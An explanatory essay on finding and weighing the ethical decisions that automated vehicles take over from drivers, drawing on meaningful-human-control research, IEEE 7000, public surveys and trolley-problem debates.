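A crash involving an Uber test car shows how this works for the operator's role. The car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines this crash and two involving Teslas. The Uber system detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car needed to brake. Uber had disabled emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert the operator when braking was needed. The operator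 was distracted and acted less than a second before impact.

Calvert and colleagues judged the tracing condition in words, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

| Aspect | What happened | Score | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | The system was steering and controlling the speed | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | An operator sat at the wheel with the job of stepping in | 4 | 4 |
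| C. Understanding and using the system | People watch poorly when they have little else to do, and this car gave no alert to brake | 2 | 2 |
| D. Understanding moral responsibility | An operator could be expected to know that a missed hazard might kill someone | 4 | 2 |

The operator's score of 4 for moral understanding can't raise the result, because knowing that a mistake could kill someone does not make a person able to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who is blamed for something they could not control. The table also points to the earlier decision to disable the emergency braking, which passed a split-second decision back to a person whose job gave them little to do until that moment. A list of ethical considerations should record who made that choice and why they thought the operator could cope.

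Calvert and colleagues find the opposite problem among the designers, who understood the system's limits but seemed not to fully accept that they might be to blame for an accident. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes largely from company disclaimers, and an engineer may feel responsible despite what the company's lawyers have written.

Adding the designers also exposes a weakness in the scoring rule. If they get 4 for understanding the system (C) and 2 for accepting responsibility (D), the highest C is now the designers' 4 and the highest D is the operator's 4, so the final result rises to 4. The car looks almost fully traceable, although nobody scores high on both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that accidents become far more likely when the two qualities belong to different people. An assessor could avoid the problem by taking the lower of C and D for each role before choosing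 the best role. Both roles would then get 2, and the result would show the gap again.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

The theory does not list the reasons a vehicle should respond to. To collect them, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of the 35 specialists they approached for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Twelve interviewees came from universities and six from industry, and they worked on subjects such as motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. The researchers asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers by type of reason and by whose reasons they were.

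They arrived at thirteen categories. Four concern safety and control: minimising risk, watching the road continuously, allowing for drivers' limited attention, and giving clear warning before a person has to take over. Five concern other people and shared rules: obeying the law, behaving in ways others see as legitimate, adapting to local customs, managing interactions, and treating people fairly. The other four are efficiency, comfort, acceptance by users and the public, and environmental responsibility.

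Some of the categories overlap in ways that matter to a designer. Comfort can affect safety, because an anxious passenger may take over at a dangerous moment, as one expert noted. Another expert observed that a vehicle aiming for zero risk might never move.

Suryana and colleagues then showed the experts a video of an everyday problem. An automated vehicle taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty at the moment, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

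The experts disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist, because its makers had programmed it to obey the law and avoid risk. Others expected it to overtake, and several thought the person inside would take control to do so. One expert believed British law would allow the manoeuvre if the cyclist was travelling below 10 mph.

Only one expert, the specialist in law, said the vehicle *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, even across the lines. They argued that a slow vehicle would disrupt the traffic behind it and could create new risks, that its passenger would become frustrated, and that the cyclist might find being followed by a car stressful. They accepted that overtaking could break the law, but generally thought that strict obedience should not override safety and traffic flow.

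Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. When strict obedience to the law gets in the way of values such as comfort or efficiency, the vehicle should do what is practical, provided it remains fully safe. Obeying the law is still the default, and any departure must be tightly limited and justified by a higher-priority value.

The recommendation to overtake is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers asked the experts what they believed would happen and did not directly ask what ought to happen. The "should" answers came from experts who chose to offer them. The experts also used safety to argue both for and against overtaking, so an engineer can't use "safety first" to decide whether to pass. One expert thought it safer to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another thought it safer to keep the traffic moving.

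Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 mph and overtakes a cyclist travelling at 15. It pulls out 15 metres behind the bicycle and returns 15 metres ahead of it. Adding about 6 metres for the lengths of the vehicle and the bicycle, it has to gain about 36 metres on the cyclist. That takes just over five seconds, in which the vehicle covers about 72 metres. A car coming the other way at 30 mph would cover another 72, so the vehicle needs a clear view of nearly 145 metres, plus a safety margin. A lane that looks empty is safe to use only if the vehicle can see that far along it. Engineers now have to choose the safety margin, which drivers used to judge by eye.

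### From reasons to steering

Suryana's (2026) Delft doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, revises the order of priorities for the cyclist case. The safety of vulnerable road users, such as the cyclist, comes above everything else. Overall traffic safety and obeying regulations are important but conditional, and values such as comfort count only when they do not compromise safety. This is clearer than "safety first", because the impatience of drivers in the queue can no longer justify passing too close to the bicycle. It helps less if the oncoming vehicle is a motorcycle, since its rider is vulnerable too.

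Suryana also enables a vehicle to use people's reasons by adding a supervisory layer to its existing controller. The controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the vehicle's motion a short way ahead and chooses the steering and speed that best meet its goals. The supervisory layer checks how well the vehicle's behaviour fits people's reasons and signals that a change is needed when the fit is poor. Another of Suryana's methods scores possible paths before the vehicle chooses one.

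*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a simulation of a vehicle behind a cyclist, run with and without the supervisory layer. Without the layer, the vehicle followed the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds, while its fit with human reasons worsened. With the layer, it overtook the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds. Its scores for fit with human reasons fell while it was close to the cyclist, and the policymaker's score fell further while it was in the wrong lane. Every score returned to 1 once the vehicle was back in its own lane.

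When the score returns to 1, it shows that the vehicle is back in the right lane, but a policymaker who paints a solid line wants drivers not to cross it at all, and returning does not undo the crossing. The policymaker may also want to know how often the fleet leaves the lane. Still, the numbers show what was traded, so a regulator could ask why saving 17 seconds justified breaking the rule. That question is harder to ask about a system that combines everything into a single unexplained number.

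### When people's reasons conflict

The passenger wants to reach the meeting, the cyclist wants space, and the road authority wants vehicles to keep to their side of the road. Tracking requires the vehicle to respond to the "relevant" reasons, but the theory does not specify which of these are relevant or which should take priority. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the choice as a matter for society, one that nobody can or should standardise once and for all. Suryana and colleagues asked their experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker, but left analysing the answers for later work.

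Some reasons should not count at all. Calvert and colleagues imagine a driver who wants to get home so badly that he would ignore a stop sign, and they hope an automated vehicle would stop anyway. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues more generally in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons, the considerations that really justify an action, and that a design that tracks the wrong kind of reasons is morally problematic. Suryana and colleagues adopt this distinction, but an expert's opinion that a consideration justifies overtaking does not show that it does.

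Veluwenkamp also raises a deeper difficulty, arguing that tracking can help work out who is responsible, as the Delft theory intends, only if reasons are relative to particular people. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, hold instead that reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, the prospect of an injured cyclist gives everyone, including the cyclist and the engineer, the same reason to prevent the injury. An engineer who accepts the Delft theory may therefore have taken a side in a philosophical dispute without noticing. Veluwenkamp offers the theory's supporters three possible responses.

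The problem is less serious for someone listing ethical considerations. Asking what the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority each want is a good way to find considerations, whichever theory of reasons is right. The people in charge of the list still have to decide which considerations justify the vehicle's behaviour and should write down why.

### Can anyone measure tracking?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede that ideas such as responsibility will always keep a qualitative element. They report that earlier work could express only some of the links between human reasons and vehicle behaviour as equations, and could not do so, for example, for the influence of society's values on acceptable risk. Suryana's dissertation does not establish a "ground-truth" measure for checking other measures, and its empirical studies cover only one reason, safety. In a proposition submitted with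 the dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement that a system is "fully under meaningful human control".

Suryana found that recorded driving data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events but cannot establish tracing, because two drivers may react identically yet differ in whether they feel responsible. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* draws on interviews with people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". They tended to feel safer and trust the system more when it tracked their reasons for driving tasks, such as making safe manoeuvres. This is encouraging, but the evidence about tracking came from the same interviews as the evidence about safety and trust, and someone who felt unsafe would probably also describe the car as ignoring what they wanted. A driver can also feel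 safe in a car that frightens a cyclist.

A more direct test would change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes with them. *CARE-Drive* (2026) does this with vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text, using the case of the cyclist and the double yellow lines. An engineer could test an ordinary controller similarly by adding a child to the bicycle or a hill that hides the road ahead. If the vehicle overtakes in the same way, it is not tracking a reason most people would consider relevant. Such a test can reveal particular failures even without a complete measure of human control.

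### Who speaks for the cyclist?

Eighteen people can suggest questions but are too few to settle them. Five of the thirteen categories, including environmental responsibility, are each based on one expert's answers. That doesn't matter much for finding considerations, because one person can notice something everyone else missed. It matters more when Suryana and colleagues derive an order of priority from the categories.

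*Processed data from expert interviews on reasons and principles* (2025) includes two checks on the analysis. One concerns saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes, and the other measures how much more the people sorting the answers agreed than they would have by chance. These checks are sensible, but they cannot show what a different group would have said. Saturation among specialists suggests that another specialist would add little, but a bus driver or a parent cycling with a child on the back might still add a good deal.

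Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their experts came mainly from the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. They suggest bringing in regulators, insurers and urban planners, and recommend testing the guidelines with users. But the cyclist in the video is not a user of the vehicle, and the experts who thought she would dislike being followed were guessing. The interviews could not establish whether cyclists would rather have a car behind them for another half minute or beside them for a few seconds.

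## Finding transferred decisions by starting from the people affected

A third way of finding transferred decisions starts with the people a vehicle affects, whether or not they ever drove, and works back to whoever now makes the decisions that matter to them. It covers people such as cyclists, whom an inventory of drivers' tasks leaves out. Researchers can ask cyclists how they feel about a car behind them instead of guessing.

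When a woman who uses a wheelchair takes an ordinary taxi to hospital, the driver finds a place with room for the ramp, straps down her chair and sees her to the right entrance. Only pulling in is part of the dynamic driving task, so an analyst who starts from driving tasks could easily miss that a driverless taxi has nobody to do the rest. Taxi drivers also choose where to wait between fares. With driverless taxis, a fleet operator makes that choice, and if it sends twenty taxis to a quiet street at two in the morning, the residents have a complaint that has little to do with how the taxis drive.

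Borenstein (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, counts pedestrians, cyclists, skateboarders and people in other vehicles among those outside an automated vehicle. Some decisions that affect them are made away from the road. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a company that chooses a cheaper technology even though a more expensive one would substantially improve the car's decisions. They also ask how long cars with outdated safety equipment should stay in use.

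Much of this work draws on value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a technology affects directly or indirectly, what each of them values, and where those values conflict.

### IEEE 7000, step by step

The engineering association IEEE approved a procedure of this kind, IEEE 7000-2021, in June 2021, and the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), followed. The standard is voluntary and applies to any product or service, not just vehicles. Its vice-chair, Sarah Spiekermann, explains in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022) that "ethical" here means compatible with the values of the communities where people will use the product.

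In the first of the procedure's five processes, the team describes how the system will operate and in what surroundings. For a driverless taxi service, the surroundings would include the hospital entrance, the school and the streets without dropped kerbs. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) say the team should do this before looking at any list of approved values. They describe how students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a clothes shop. One group read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that getting help on the spot, which the list had not brought up, mattered most. Because the groups differed both in reading the list and in visiting the shop, the comparison can't show whether the list misled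 the first group or the visit helped the second.

In the second process, the team and a broad group of stakeholders look for values by asking three questions, each taken from a moral theory:

- What would the system do, good or bad, to human, social and economic values if people used it at scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to the character of the people affected over the long term? (virtue ethics)
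- Which personal principles does the team think are important enough to preserve? (duty ethics)

A parent answering the second question about the taxi might worry that children who grow up with cars that always stop won't learn to look before crossing. An engineer answering the third might say that nobody should leave a confused old man on the wrong side of a hospital car park.

These questions produce many answers. Across three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each, and students examining a telemedicine start-up found 54 distinct ways its platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. The team therefore groups the answers under "core values", which people want for their own sake, and "value qualities", the specific ways a core value is realised or undermined. It draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps in each group. Executives and stakeholder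 representatives then rank the groups using seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and whether the organisation's leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking.

The third process turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", preferably with a testable threshold. In the fourth process, engineers identify what could stop the system from meeting the requirement and design a control against each threat. Where the stakes are high, they also estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and document the risk that remains. Some requirements need no engineering. For example, a shop or taxi company that offers a help button has to employ enough people to answer it.

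The fifth process, transparency management, concerns how the organisation shares what it decided. Its main record is the value register, a numbered chain from each core value to the resulting controls. An entry for the wheelchair user might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Core value | Independence |
| Value quality | Getting out of the taxi without a helper |
| Requirement | The taxi stops within 10 metres of a dropped kerb, with 2.5 metres clear for the ramp |
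| Threat | A delivery van occupies the space |
| Control | The taxi offers the passenger the two nearest alternatives |
| Check in service | How often wheelchair users have to get out somewhere unsuitable |

The entry shows who made a decision before and who makes it now. A taxi driver used to choose the stopping place. Software now chooses it within limits that engineers set, and the control gives the passenger part of the choice. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, an organisation can also use the register to look up why it made or failed to make a decision, and can reopen the analysis when unexpected effects appear.

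A "Value Lead" guides the work and mediates between engineers, managers and stakeholders, but is explicitly not in charge of ethics. *Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)*, an online guide for software teams, lists the standard's other roles, including a top management champion, a risk lead, a user advocate and a transparency manager. A user advocate could speak for the woman in the wheelchair, but the resident kept awake by waiting taxis is not a user, so the team would have to make sure someone speaks for him.

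### Harms, benefits and consent

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, starts from ethical hazards, which it defines as potential sources of damage to psychological, social or environmental well-being. Designers look for these hazards, judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce the risk, much as safety engineers do with physical injury. One hazard is deception, as when a taxi has a strip of lights that follows a pedestrian like a pair of eyes, and a child may believe that the taxi has understood what she is about to do. A list of driving tasks would include signalling, but it would not necessarily prompt anyone to ask what the signal leads a child to believe.

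Whether a service is acceptable overall depends on more than its hazards. To address that wider question, researchers at the University of York adapted the assurance case, a structured argument that safety engineers use to justify confidence in a system. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a template based on four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice, with transparency in a supporting role. Engineers, operators or regulators can use the template to defend or challenge a claim that a system is ethically acceptable in a particular setting. The paper applies it to a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre.

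The table illustrates how such an argument might begin. Consent belongs under autonomy, in the last column.

| Group | Benefit | Harm or risk | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | Travel without arranging a driver | Being stranded if the ramp jams | They book the ride, though some may have no alternative |
| Pedestrians | Fewer drunk or distracted drivers | A fault that every taxi in the fleet shares | Nobody asked them |
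| Residents near waiting areas | Possibly none | Noise and lost parking | Only if the city consults them |
| Human taxi drivers | Possibly none | Lost income | Very little |

Justice requires a company to weigh the benefits in the second column against the burdens in the third for each group, as well as in total. The residents get noise and possibly nothing else, and a shorter journey for somebody across town does not compensate them. Pedestrians may benefit overall, but they take on a new kind of risk without having agreed to it. That is a reason to hold the fleet to a stricter standard towards them than towards its passengers, although the table doesn't show how much stricter it should be.

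### Choosing, travelling and having a say

In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) build on a report by a European expert group to distinguish three things that respect for autonomy can mean.

One sense of autonomy is deciding how to drive. A driver who stays well back from a pedestrian expresses care for her. If engineers fix the distance, the driver loses that choice. Santoni de Sio and Fossa think this is a reason to prefer systems that leave some control with the driver. A task list handles this sense of autonomy well because it shows exactly which choices the driver has lost.

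Autonomy can also mean being able to travel, and so to work, see friends and get medical care. The wheelchair user had no driving decisions to lose. If the taxi suits her, she gains the decision about when to leave the house, which used to depend on when a relative was free. That decision passes from one person to another, not from a driver to a vehicle. This kind of autonomy also favours full automation, since many people who cannot drive would be unable to take over when the car could not cope. Respect for autonomy can therefore support opposite designs, and a company that promises it should specify whose autonomy it means.

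The last is having a say in transport policy. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall the social scientist David Collingridge's complaint that officials planning a road asked citizens which route it should take but not whether they needed it. A city could make the same mistake by agreeing to admit robotaxis and only then asking residents where the cars may stop. Santoni de Sio and Fossa also warn that cars designed for wealthy, able-bodied drivers are unlikely to give anyone else the promised independence. Deciding who gets a service greatly affects people's lives, but an analysis of driving tasks would leave that decision out.

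### How three values entered a controller

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and other engineers at Stanford University applied value-sensitive design to a crossing much like the one near the hospital, where a large stationary vehicle hides anyone stepping out. They named safety, legality and mobility as values that human drivers balance and by which the public will probably judge automated vehicles. They then wrote a speed controller and tested it on a real vehicle on a closed course.

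The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The vehicle estimates the probability that somebody is crossing and updates the estimate with each sensor reading. It then chooses the speed with the best expected total of rewards and penalties. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) gives the figures for a simulation of this problem. The paper does not assign the figures to values, so the last column is an interpretation.

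| Event | Points | Closest value |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle reaches the end of its path | +100 | Mobility |
| It keeps moving while a pedestrian is crossing | −50 | Legality, and safety |
| It exceeds 6 metres per second (13 mph) when it can't see a pedestrian crossing | −5 | Safety |

The figures contain several ethical decisions. Failing to yield to someone who is crossing loses 50 points, so if there is a one-in-ten chance that someone is crossing, the expected penalty for continuing to move is 5 points. Leaving later rewards aside, that is the same as the penalty for passing the hidden area too fast. There is also no separate penalty for hitting someone, so a vehicle that rolls past a metre in front of a pedestrian loses the same 50 points as one that knocks her down.

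Thornton compared this controller with a simpler one that slowed in proportion to how much of the scene its sensors could not observe. With a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, the simpler controller slowed, sped up again and narrowly missed her. The new controller slowed to about 2 metres per second and then got stuck behind the parked vehicle, because at low speed its steering system planned less far ahead and could no longer find a way round. Thornton judged the new controller too conservative. When the pedestrian was in plain view, it barely got past the parked vehicle, then stopped for her correctly.

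The reward for mobility was the largest number in the table, but the vehicle still failed to move, so predicting its behavior from the values in the code would have given the wrong result. Value-sensitive design allows for this by repeating the design process, and Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), reports two rounds of work on the crossing.

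The thesis also compares duty-based ethics to a mathematical rule, which the controller may not break, and consequentialism to a cost, which it weighs against other costs. In the simulation, the duty to yield was a cost, so a large enough reward elsewhere could in principle outweigh it. A pedestrian might well care more about whether yielding is treated as a rule or a cost than about whether the penalty is 50 or 60. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that design choices in this kind of mathematics matter far more morally than the imaginary crashes that dominate public debate.

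### Are the values too vague?

"Safety, legality and mobility" could apply to almost any vehicle, and the phrase is too general to derive a penalty of 5 from. Car companies in the United States raised a similar difficulty after the federal road safety regulator asked them in 2016 to describe voluntarily how they had dealt with ethical considerations. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) reports that some manufacturers and engineering bodies supported the idea but pointed out that they had no engineering method for doing it. The regulator dropped the item a year later.

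Millar and colleagues think engineers have good reason to resist open-ended methods, because engineering depends on efficiency, reliability and consistency. They therefore turned value-sensitive design into a fixed series of short exercises and tried it in a four-hour workshop with 16 people from companies connected with automated vehicles. The groups considered a car travelling at 25 mph, 100 feet from a crossing, with a pedestrian at the kerb who has a 20% probability of stepping out. They had five minutes to list everyone affected, aiming for at least 20. They then chose a few stakeholders from the list, wrote down those stakeholders' goals and values, and completed the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …".

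With a half-second reaction time and firm braking, the car needs about 52 feet to stop, so it can carry on for another second or so and still stop if she steps out. The reason to slow early is that she can't know the car will stop, and may wait, hurry or turn back. "The passenger's mobility conflicts with the pedestrian's confidence" is still vague, but unlike "safety" alone, it gives an engineer a reason to measure how pedestrians react to early and late braking.

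Spiekermann and Winkler use testable requirements to reduce vagueness. A passenger could hardly dispute "independence", but she can object that the 10 metres in the wheelchair example is too far. Somebody still has to choose that distance, though, and a threshold can look more objective than it is.

### When the people affected disagree

Reed Mobility, a British consultancy, led a study of what the public wants from a self-driving bus. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) presents the results, which come from 1,502 responses to an online survey and two workshops in London with 15 people in total. Survey respondents rated statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

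| The bus should … | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |
| put its passengers first if it can't avoid hitting another vehicle | 5.23 |
| take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at some risk to passengers | 6.96 |
| break a road rule to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| not break a road rule just to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |

The last statement's example was crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist. Several specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed favoured doing roughly that. The situations differ, as one involves a British bus and the other a car taking someone to a meeting, but a team that consulted only the specialists would not have expected the public's answer.

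The rating of 5.23 does not show a clear preference, because a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint and almost equal numbers chose each end of the scale. In the workshops, people disagreed about whether the bus should brake hard for a dog if passengers might fall. One participant would rather have endangered a moped rider than the dog, because the rider was illegally following too closely.

Reed and colleagues also tried to calculate how much respondents cared about eight factors by counting each statement for or against them. Trust scored highest and cost lowest, with legality surprisingly far down. They explain that legality scored low because some statements set it against avoiding a collision or letting an ambulance through. In the workshops, by contrast, participants treated obeying the rules as close to non-negotiable. The ranking depended partly on which conflicts the researchers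 chose to ask about, and a company ranking values under IEEE 7000 could have the same problem.

Reed and colleagues call the points of broad agreement "ethical red lines". Self-driving vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally, and take no risks to save time or money. A designer can use these to rule out some options, but not to decide how slowly to pass a parked van, since some risk remains at any practical speed.

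Ranking the values does not settle the conflict either. Spiekermann and Winkler do not want core values treated as trade-offs, but putting safety above mobility would, if taken literally, mean the taxi could never drive. Millar and colleagues offer more usable responses. A team can remove a conflict, for instance with a footbridge that lets both cars and pedestrians keep moving. It can also compromise, so that each side gets part of what it wants, or trade one value away. Most decisions at the crossing will be compromises, and the list of ethical considerations should record who gave up what, including any group that objected.

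Consultation also has gaps. Reed and colleagues recruited mostly through Facebook, and their workshops included only adults. Children use crossings too, and are among the hardest people to see behind a parked van.

### Does any of it reach the code?

A company might interview everyone affected, fill in a register and still ship the same software. The Stanford work shows that values can be built into a controller, but a small university team wrote that controller itself, with three penalties and rewards that anyone can inspect. Opaque software may have no line of code where a value such as "−50" could be entered. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (Umbrello and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes opacity as one of the main difficulties in designing autonomous systems.

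Spiekermann and Winkler's cases suggest that management can be as much of an obstacle as mathematics. At the telemedicine company, the business purpose was already fixed, and managers were not very willing to change it. The technology chief of a UNICEF platform said the method would change "80–85%" of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler, who helped create the method, report that it detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development, but this figure doesn't show how many harms were prevented.

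Suppliers add to the difficulty, because a taxi company may buy its pedestrian-recognition software from a firm that won't reveal how the software works. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that a company may have to give up such a supplier and build the component itself, which few taxi operators could afford.

The company can still test what the vehicle does without finding "independence" in its neural network. It can count how often the vehicle leaves a wheelchair user on the wrong side of a high kerb, and refuse to release an update that raises the count. Such a test works only for requirements that somebody thought to write down, and it must include wheelchair users as passengers on real streets before the service opens.

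## Which decisions raise the hardest questions: everyday driving or unavoidable crashes

A company that breaks driving into parts, asks whose reasons its vehicle follows and consults the people affected will identify many transferred decisions. Its engineers can't study them all with equal care, and people have long disagreed about which deserve the most attention. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that the question of how to program a vehicle for an accident has dominated the discussion. Critics of that emphasis think decisions about crossings, cyclists and following distances matter more.

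### Programming for a crash

In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Philosophers use such cases to ask why some ways of sacrificing one person to save five seem permissible while others, such as killing a healthy patient for their organs, do not. When the trolley is replaced by an automated car with failed brakes, the puzzle starts to look like an engineering task, because somebody has to decide in advance what the car will do.

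Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argues that better technology will not remove the task. Even a vehicle with perfect sensors may be waiting at a red light, hemmed in on all sides, when a distracted lorry driver comes up from behind. In his main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate one. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back but probably ends in a severe collision. Goodall suggests a primitive formula for comparing the options:

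*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) × P(*x* | *X*)

For each path, the software multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose the head-on crash scores 6 and the failed squeeze 10 (both numbers are invented). Squeezing past then has the lower total only if the bus has more than a 40% chance of swinging back. Goodall considers the probabilities the most technically complex part of the calculation and the severity scores the most morally difficult. The total also doesn't show who is hurt. Driving off the bridge injures only the people in the car, while the other two options may injure people on the bus.

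### Forty million answers

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) tried to find out what the public would want in such cases. In 2016 they launched a website that showed visitors a car about to crash and two possible outcomes. For example, staying on course might kill three elderly people crossing against the lights, while swerving might kill a man, a woman and a boy in the car. Visitors chose the outcome they preferred for each of 13 crashes in a session. The scenarios varied the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were inside the car, and whether the car had to swerve.

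The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each picture varied several features at once, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that separates the effect of each feature. Respondents most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They had only weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

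Answers also differed by region. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, a broadly Eastern group, including Japan and Indonesia, showed a much weaker preference for sparing the young. A Southern group, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, showed a stronger preference.

Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know these preferences, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they reject. They do not think policymakers must follow those preferences. The respondents to their online survey chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. They also knew exactly who would die in each scenario, which no car could know.

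Forcing people to choose may also have produced some of the preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked British and American participants similar questions but gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of participants saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. The Moral Machine team replied that this option sounded attractive partly because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. In a second study, where the option did mention killing, support for it fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status.

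The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to state their preferences directly and could choose to treat groups equally. These visitors still favoured the young but no longer favoured people of high social status. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and that starting position may have influenced the final answer.

Even a perfect survey would not show which rule is right. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine website made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build the bias into cars. People's preferences can also conflict. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that the Moral Machine researchers had found that people want their own car to protect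 its occupants and everyone else's to minimise overall harm.

Nyholm also reports the philosopher John Harris's objection that life-and-death rules should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not from reactions to cartoons. The public can still be involved. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who insist that the public has to decide whom to save. A public decision can give a rule legitimacy that a company's choice would lack, but the people making it still need reasons, which a count of clicks doesn't provide.

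### The case for everyday driving

Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that trolley cases rest on assumptions that are in tension with one another. For instance, a car with failed brakes has to be too damaged to stop but sound enough to steer accurately into one group of people instead of another. Himmelreich also thinks trolley cases focus on one person's moral choice, when a political answer is needed because people who disagree about ethics have to share the same roads.

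Himmelreich would rather start with everyday situations, such as a pedestrian crossing. These require specific answers, and because a fleet repeats those answers everywhere, small differences add up. They also involve values other than safety. The law may require a driver to yield at a marked crossing but not a few metres further on, so a company that designs for its own legal protection could produce a car that yields to pedestrians only at marked crossings. In a popular article, *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction. He accepts that they will happen over enough miles and that engineers have to program the vehicle to respond, so his argument does not rely on their being rare.

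Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The ethics of accident-algorithms for self-driving cars*, identify other differences between the trolley problem and crashes involving automated vehicles. The bystander at the switch decides alone and on the spot, knows what will happen, and can ignore who caused the danger. Many people plan a car's response in advance, for uncertain events, and moral and legal responsibility matter a great deal. In a later chapter, Nyholm is more sympathetic to the comparison, and he thinks that even listing the differences helps to show what matters in real crashes.

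Researchers also disagree about the physics. According to *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the dilemma disappears once vehicle dynamics are taken into account, because the best response is always the car's best emergency stop. Goodall, by contrast, expects that combining braking with swerving will often be better at highway speeds.

Rough figures suggest that the answer depends on speed. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 82 metres to stop, leaving out reaction time. If it uses the same grip to swerve two metres sideways, it travels only about 26 metres forward. At 20 mph it needs 6.7 metres to stop and 7.3 to swerve. An emergency stop therefore looks like a sound default for a slow city taxi. The choice is harder for a lorry on a motorway, since swerving might save the person ahead but endanger someone in the next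 lane.

Everyday driving needs a standard of its own, because avoiding collisions is only part of driving well. *Being good (at driving)*, a 2025 paper by Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, several of whom work at Waymo, proposes one called "drivership". It begins with Henry Bliss, the first person killed by a car in the United States. In 1899 he stepped off a New York streetcar and into the path of a car passing unusually close because of a parked truck. New York had no traffic code for the driver to break, but the driver could still have expected passengers to step down there and slowed.

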